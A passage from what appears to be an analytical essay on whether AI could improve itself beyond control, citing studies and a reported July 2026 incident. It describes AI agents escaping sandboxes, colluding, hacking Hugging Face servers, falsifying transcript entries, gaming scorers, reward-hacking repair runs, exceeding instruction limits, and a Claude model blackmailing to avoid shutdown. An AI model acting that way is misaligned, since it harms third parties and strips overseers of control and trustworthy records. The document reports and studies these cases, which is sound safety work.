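Self-training is a more direct form of inheritance, since a model learns from its own output. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a method that teaches a model to answer a question the same way however it is worded. The experiment started with a model trained to give subtly risky financial advice. Consistency training can entrench such a fault because the model's own answers serve as the standard. The method is meant to make models more reliable, but it does so only if their answers are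 good to begin with.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that models could lose some of their safety training as they learned from tasks they had generated themselves. They also found that an agent that stored and reused memories of its past work refused harmful requests less often, even though its weights had not changed. Nobody planted these faults. A standard safety test could detect the loss, but only if the developers repeated it after the model had changed.

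*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that the reliability of self-improvement loops depends on what checks the results. Self-training works well in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify answers. It works less well elsewhere, and models that reward themselves learn to exploit flaws in their own judgement. The survey cites a study in which nine models translated literature across seven language pairs and revised their own drafts. The revisions mainly made the translations more fluent, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy. They also moved the text towards the reviser's own style instead of correcting the draft's errors.

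This suggests that the carry-over factor, the share of an error that reaches the next generation, is low for errors that a program can check and higher for errors that only judgement can detect. Nobody has measured either value over many generations of a leading model. In almost all the systems in the survey, a person still audits the results, so there is little evidence about what happens without human auditing.

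### Repairing a fault nobody planted

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Anthropic discovered the fault the first time it assessed a model family's alignment during training. This is evidence against premise 3, because Anthropic noticed the error.

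Repeating the usual training was not enough to remove the misbehaviour. Anthropic's shorter account, *teaching claude why*, attributes much of the problem to the company's alignment training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and never involved a model using tools as an agent. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of this training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off. This fault was harder to remove than the emergent misalignment that Wang and colleagues corrected with about 120 examples, even though its cause was just as ordinary.

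AI can do some of the repair work itself. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a project in which Claude agents trained other models to do better on public safety tests. The project covered ten kinds of failure. According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect one, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

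In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for a way to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The method it chose used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit. Anthropic's full process, used for the released version, closed 72%. If results like these hold for faults that the audits do not measure, AI could reduce errors from one generation to the next with little effort.

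A later check found that the agents doing the repairs had cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. Some repeated a method until random variation gave them a better score. Reward hacking was one of the ten failures the agents were supposed to reduce. A developer who accepted those scores would have overestimated how much of a fault the method removed, and the next model would have kept more of that fault than the developer expected.

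## How much AI research AI already does, and what experts expect

Agents that repair other models are doing AI research, the work that AI will take over according to premise 1. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on AI's contribution to their research. Some figures measure the share of tasks that AI handles, and others measure how much faster people work. Neither kind directly shows how much faster AI itself is improving.

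Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and the other half planning experiments, waiting for them and judging the results. If AI does all the coding instantly, she works twice as fast. Even if AI did 90% of her work instantly, the remaining tenth would limit her to a tenfold speed-up. Her company would speed up less than she does, because her extra experiments compete for the same computers. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that the pace of AI progress would double if research staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a speed-up roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

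In a closed loop, AI does every step of AI research, including choosing the problem and deciding whether to trust the answer, and the system it builds then does the same. No company has reported achieving this. A company can automate most of its research tasks and still have to wait for people to do the rest.

### What the companies have measured

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. This share is a weak guide to how much research AI does, because when code gets cheaper, people ask for more of it, including code they would never have paid an engineer to write. Anthropic also reported a roughly eightfold rise in code output, but Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explained on the forum LessWrong why that does not mean eight times the research.

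Anthropic published a better measure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates research work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with nobody involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research was at AL3 or above, including 26% at AL4, up from 1% in March, and none was at AL5.

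A person therefore still sets the tasks and supervises the work in that 26%. Anthropic drew the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work carries risks. Another company could apply the same scale more strictly and get a much lower figure.

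In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the type of work.

| Task at OpenAI | Agents succeeded without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
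| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Agents are best at monitoring and explaining, and worst at building the systems that other work depends on. If a person has to fix three out of four pieces of code that an agent writes, the agent saves less time than you would expect from the number of attempts.

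According to OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI classifier reads the agents' sessions and judges whether each one succeeded, and the company excludes sessions whose outcome is uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks people give to agents. These changes could bias the success rate upward if researchers stop asking for things agents do badly, or downward if they trust agents more and give them harder work.

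Agents also run for far longer than before. By mid-August 2026 they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work at OpenAI's research organisation. This total measures effort, so an agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds as much to it as one that makes a discovery. Some of the effort clearly helps. After attendance fell, one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues fix failing experiments.

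OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as a full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). The question is hypothetical, but it at least makes people consider a trade-off, and the result is far below what staff say when asked how much faster they work.

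### What people still decide

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the first eight months of 2026, high-level planning made up a minimal part of what the company's agents wrote. Staff credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

This was already changing with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on its initial training said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with finding key insights, and another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. OpenAI's staff generally thought people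 were better at choosing promising directions, though one researcher had no confidence that this would last.

Experiments on this kind of judgement, which researchers call taste, suggest that the human advantage is shrinking. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude held its own 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

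Chan and colleagues add that in some situations AI systems predict which research ideas will work more accurately than human experts do. If these predictions keep improving, companies will waste less computing power on experiments that fail, and a shortage of chips will do less to hold back a runaway feedback loop.

Both results concern fairly narrow choices. Deciding which problems a company should work on for the next six months is harder to test, because nobody finds out quickly whether the choice was right. OpenAI's staff still think people make this decision better than AI does.

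Running experiments and training large models also remain slow, and people can deliberately slow them further. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI imposed stricter security on work with Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power Astra used for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Restricting one model may therefore slow its development with little effect on total research.

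### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has twice examined Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its research. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about risks from automated research. Among other weaknesses, the report used a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

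METR had its own evidence that people judge their speed badly. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust surveys about how much AI speeds people up.

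From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

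METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends heavily on method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

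METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it. If progress sped up to 1.9 times its earlier rate, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made fully autonomous contributions.

The same employees gave much higher estimates for their own work in informal Slack polls. On average, they estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because making an employee faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.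 The 12-fold and 2-fold figures can both be roughly right if most of the extra work is unimportant or has to wait for something else.

A new type of model can speed up progress for a time without any feedback from AI research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's figures are also less striking than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. However, the period Epoch measured already includes many reasoning models.

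Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they let it use their models for free.

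METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave an estimate just below two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Readers of the public version would therefore have thought Anthropic further from its threshold than its own data suggested, although the company had not hidden an enormous acceleration.

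A doubled pace is strong evidence for a weak form of premise 1, that AI now contributes substantially to better AI. It does not establish premise 2, because a one-time improvement in tools could double the pace without raising it further. METR saw no significant shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible shortages had changed several times during the eleven weeks.

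### Surveys, forecasts and warnings

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey to ask AI researchers about an intelligence explosion. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals, about 15% of those they invited. They presented some respondents with the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Just over half of this group thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

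That result shows that the idea is not a fringe belief among people who build AI, but that they disagree about it. It is a poor basis for a probability. In the same survey, respondents' combined estimate for when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For full automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, it was 2116. Since a change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years, the respondents probably did not have a precise forecast in mind. Few AI researchers have any record of predicting the progress of a whole field.

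Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal data, so they may know more. But they also work among colleagues who believe in rapid progress, and many own shares that would gain from it.

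Company leaders have been more specific. In 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at about 60% that, by the end of 2028, an AI system can build its own successor without human involvement. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target, not a forecast, and OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision, so meeting the target would not remove humans from AI research. In September 2026 the company said it had met an earlier target, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

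Others base their forecasts on recent trends. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who projects from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

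Such projections depend on when the growth slows. If AI's share of the work at AL4 kept growing exponentially at the rate that took it from 1% to 26% in five months, it would pass 100% two months later. The growth therefore has to slow, but the data cannot yet show whether that will happen near 40% or near 100%. Forecasters have also guessed too low, however. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who takes the risk of a runaway very seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

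In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown in AI development and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed.

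Everybody in that exchange has an interest in the answer. Talk of self-improving AI can attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Mandatory rules can also burden small rivals more than large companies. Nvidia earns money from every new data centre, so its chief executive has reason to play down a danger that would slow construction. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and a warning also carries risks for the company that gives it, since it invites regulators and lawsuits. It is best to check such statements against what the companies do and what outsiders with access to internal data find.

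### The view that AI is a normal technology

The best-known alternative to the runaway picture comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products on them, and adopting those products. Adoption limits the speed of change, because people have to reorganise their work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, since owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around it.

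Narayanan and Kapoor also object to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can shoot past the human level. They focus instead on power over the world, which people have been increasing with tools for centuries. In forecasting and persuasion, for example, they doubt that AI could greatly outperform trained people who use AI themselves. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, through audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs like those in stock markets.

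They answer premise 3, that the first general AI contains an error its makers missed, by arguing that companies do not hand important decisions to an untried system. An AI that misreads its instructions dangerously would first fail at something minor, and its owner would fix it or stop using it. People introduced most dangerous machines this way, which is a good reason to doubt that a company would suddenly put a badly flawed system in charge of a power grid.

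In later replies, Kapoor and Narayanan explained that "normal" does not mean harmless or predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), which they wrote with other colleagues, found that the reliability of AI agents had improved only a little while their ability rose quickly. A reliable agent gives the same good result each time and fails in predictable ways. The finding supports the sceptics' case, since a company cannot hand over a long chain of research to an agent that fails unpredictably. The Decoder also reports that a growing number of AI researchers consider language models a dead end and want new designs. If they are right, automating today's kind of research would lead to better versions of a limited technology.

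The argument about slow adoption is weakest for the case that matters here, an AI company using AI to do AI research. Such a company can adopt its own tools without waiting for hospitals, factories or regulators to change. Its work is almost entirely digital, and its staff are eager to try new tools. At OpenAI, the median researcher went from modest use of agents in January 2026 to using $2,400 worth a day, at list prices, in October. Change on this scale took decades in the factories that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

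Their point about gradual trust is stronger, but it assumes that failures in minor tasks reveal the dangerous ones. Work by Højmark and colleagues on reward-seeking suggests that a model that aims to please its grader can pass every minor test. The point about gradual trust also assumes that a system has only the power people chose to give it, but agents in 2026 sometimes obtained access nobody had granted them.

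Sceptics still have a strong argument that people would have a chance to respond. Even if AI did all of a company's research, the new system would have to deal with people, locks, laws and slow machines before it could do irreversible harm. Premise 5 covers whether this would give people enough time, which neither side can settle with figures about research productivity.

The two sides agree on several points. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to an intelligence explosion. They agreed that AI with full human abilities would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a few years, and that people should not yet let AI control critical systems. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that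 governments should watch for one. Governments have little means of doing so. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

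## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and other cases

The best evidence on whether people would stop a faulty AI system in time comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the AI-sharing platform. OpenAI has published the times of the main events, which makes it possible to estimate how long the company took to notice the problem, trace it, decide what to do and stop the agents.

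In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and was not supposed to contact the other agents.

About 1,200 agents found a way to do so anyway, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

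### Warnings from May to July

The agents first contacted one another during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent was missing a file and left a note asking for it. It left the note in an internal store from which the company's agents fetched software. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May some agents had also used the store to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI saw examples of the notes and the internet access at about that time, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the people leading the response in early July did not know about the message board.

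On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to agents in ExploitGym and saw them using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before.

On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store. The next day staff found signs that somebody had taken control of it, so they shut it down and cancelled the agents' credentials. They blocked the weaknesses they knew about and brought a rebuilt store online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July.

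Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, and set up a new message board later that day. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet and shared them. Early the next morning agents began extracting data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling a single server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. In all, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

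OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's internal systems, which triggered the alert that led to their discovery on 19 July.

### How long the response took

The table divides the response into the four parts of the time to unplug, but combines tracing and deciding because the published times do not show when one ended and the other began. All times are in UTC.

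| Part | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Agents reach the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | Security alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| Tracing and deciding | Security alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Staff begin stopping the test, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Carrying out | Staff begin stopping the test, 19 July, 17:37 | Staff shut down a leftover version of the model, 29 July | About 10 days |

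These times come from OpenAI alone. METR did not check them, because the company's response was outside the scope of its investigation.

Staff began stopping the test before they had a full explanation, and connected the activity with the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July. Even so, in the five and a half hours after the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. One agent also created a new administrator account, which staff deleted that night.

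OpenAI took days to find and shut down every copy of the models involved, even though they were its own. It had blocked new runs of ExploitGym by 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the model's family was shut down, but on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another, little-used version from the family.

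The attack had mostly died down a week before OpenAI's alert. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, and all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, in which case the attack died down partly by luck.

Whether noticing was the slow part of finding the problem, as it appears in the table, depends on the starting date. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing the store in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. They traced the problem correctly after the alert on 27 June, but the company then took 22 days to begin the stop that lasted. The break-in at Hugging Face began 14 days into that period. A quicker alarm would have done little good, because the people who saw the evidence did not think it justified stopping the test. OpenAI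 accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Impossible tasks, a shared store and a wrong guess

Nobody told the agents to attack anyone, and no single cause of the incident was exotic.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the specified weakness does not allow a break-in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning effort.

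The software store was meant to make the agents safer by supplying the packages they needed without giving them internet access. But all the agents used the same store, so they could see traces of one another's activity. They made contact through the store and also got out through it, which fits Perrow's warning that safety devices create new ways for a system to fail.

The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of setting up the new board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags for full marks. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face's servers held clues about it. OpenAI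 notes that this effort did not improve their scores.

The two investigations differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a main reason for the attack, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. METR examined 100 agents from the hour when the most joined, and found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. Most were therefore doing both. An AI model did this classification, and METR did not check it closely.

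Either way, the agents were seeking a high score, as their training had taught them to, and were not trying to escape from people. The incident is strong evidence for premise 3, that makers can miss an error in a capable system, because OpenAI had not discovered before the test that its model would break into other companies' computers when it could not solve a problem.

### How the agents worked together

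The main message board started with one request for help, from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later 53 agents were posting, a doubling about every half hour. Over the next three hours the number rose only to 76. It grew again when OpenAI unknowingly added to the problem by launching more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

About ten hours after setting up the board, the founding agent handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer divided the work of deceiving the scorer among hundreds of agents. METR sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received assignments that originated with the newcomer. The later attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work but was led by other agents.

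Agents often put the group ahead of their own tasks. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail those tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then decided that its chances were already close to zero and that sacrificing itself was rational.

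The group also developed rules. Agents could claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal, and after a case of mistaken identity on 13 July some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first obeyed. The agents could therefore restrain one another over a particular tactic while all continuing the break-in.

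Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, all of them apparently small tests. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people, but people need the same records to trace a fault. METR had far too many transcripts to read by hand, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It saw no sign that these agents had lied but could not rule it out, the same problem the engineers had in the constructed scenario.

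### Whether any agent told a human

No agent reported the others to people. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six. Some thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to reach a human and did not look for one. Some reported their concerns to the message board instead, as if it had authority over them.

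Many agents recognized that the attack was wrong. One refused to take part after concluding that another agent was uploading malicious data. Another wrote that breaking into outside systems was beyond its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were breaking in. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack.

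This weakens the hope that AI systems will expose one another. If the 700 attackers had decided independently, the lack of any report would mean that each had less than about a 0.4% chance of making one. But they probably did not decide independently, since nearly all ran the same model and could read one another's reasons for going ahead. Most of the conditions that Drexler thinks make collusion easier were present.

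The incident was not a fair test of AI monitors, though, because OpenAI had not asked any of these agents to watch the others, rewarded them for reporting, or given them an obvious way to do it. It shows that agents with a common task will not necessarily monitor each other unprompted. A separate monitor with a different model and a direct way to alert staff might behave very differently.

### How the fault outlasted its repair

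Rebuilding the store erased the messages but did not change the agents' habits. The internal research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. When it lost its old means of communication, it found a new one within three days.

OpenAI later searched the records of the training runs that produced the model. In one run, agents increasingly probed the computers around them for ways past a restriction. The rate of unauthorised contact between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. Another had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time. The website offered no way to set the time, so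 the agent took control of the computer and changed it.

This supports part of premise 4, because a fault grew during ordinary training, as reward-seeking did in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. It does not show that a model passed the fault on to a successor it had built, since people designed this training and started the runs.

Agents can also leave behind tools and access that let the next generation start where they stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, came across material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator rights. The carry-over factor calculation counted only errors that pass from one model to the next through training, so it left out these tools and access. Restoring an older copy of the weights would not remove them.

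### Other escapes in 2026

In July, in another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, OpenAI paused internal use of an experimental model built to work alone for long periods, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. It posted on public pages of GitHub, a code-sharing site, although its instructions limited it to the messaging service Slack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the model had used and resumed limited use.

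The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem in its evaluations. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while trying to get into a simulated network. In one, it used an access key that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The institute said a possible cause was that the testers had not explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. The case adds to the evidence that one company's stray agent can make another's more dangerous, even if neither company knows the other is involved.

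Besides introducing new rules, OpenAI responded to the July incident by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also expanded its AI monitors, which add an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models they watch.

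On 20 September, with the new defences in place, an agent in training escaped through a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Its task was to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, but its search tool had returned irrelevant results. OpenAI reported that its monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, that reviewers stepped in 3 minutes later and that they ended the run after 2.5 hours.

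This was a large improvement on the 11.5 days OpenAI had needed to notice the July escape, but still slower than the limit of about an hour in the company's own rules. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a kill switch failed, which may explain some of the delay.

OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect it if it did, but only the second assumption held. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training signal had correctly penalised the escape. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses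 Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months.

The September case is good evidence that monitors can shorten the time to unplug, but it was easier than the July one. It involved a single agent, which used its access to ask a chatbot for help, and the company had spent two months preparing for this sort of event.

### Warning shot or ordinary security failure?

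OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Transformer, a publication about AI, called it a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control, because the models pursued their goal in a way their makers did not want. It also said that the safeguards being disabled during the incident is little comfort, since AI companies run models without them internally. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

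Others saw mainly a security problem. Engadget, in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, blamed failed safeguards in a research setting with limited protections and did not think rogue agents were about to take over. Tech Policy Press argued that no single company can secure AI agents and that internet operators will have to do it together. The events support that argument, since Hugging Face shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's alert.

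In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins described OpenAI's announcement as a public relations exercise first and an admission of fault second. OpenAI does have a commercial reason to advertise how powerful its models are, but Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and METR examined the agents' transcripts itself. OpenAI's later report also included embarrassing details that a publicity campaign would have left out, such as the advice on 27 June.

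The incident was both a security failure and a case of misalignment. Ordinary security failures let the agents out of their sandboxes, and better isolation would have prevented this. But a security weakness normally does harm only when an attacker exploits it, and here the attacker was the company's own model, which kept trying to complete an impossible task. In a later test, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the company's products, so the fault depended heavily on the setting. The first general AI would probably first run in a research setting, where such protections have often been missing.

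Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. Transformer used the term for an AI acting in ways its makers did not intend. In a stricter sense it was not loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop the agents and withdraw the model. There is also little sign that the agents would have resisted being disconnected. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some of the remaining agents assumed that a service was down and waited for it to return.

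The agents did not improve themselves either. They shared discoveries and built better tools, so later agents could do things the first ones could not, but the models they ran on stayed the same. The incident therefore gives no evidence of how fast a feedback runaway would grow, but it does provide a real response time to compare with such growth. OpenAI began to stop the test 11.7 days after the agents first reached the internet in July, and in that time a problem that doubled daily would have grown about 3,400-fold. In September the company ended the run in less than three hours, during which the same problem would have grown by about 8%.

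## Tests of shutdown and of AI monitors

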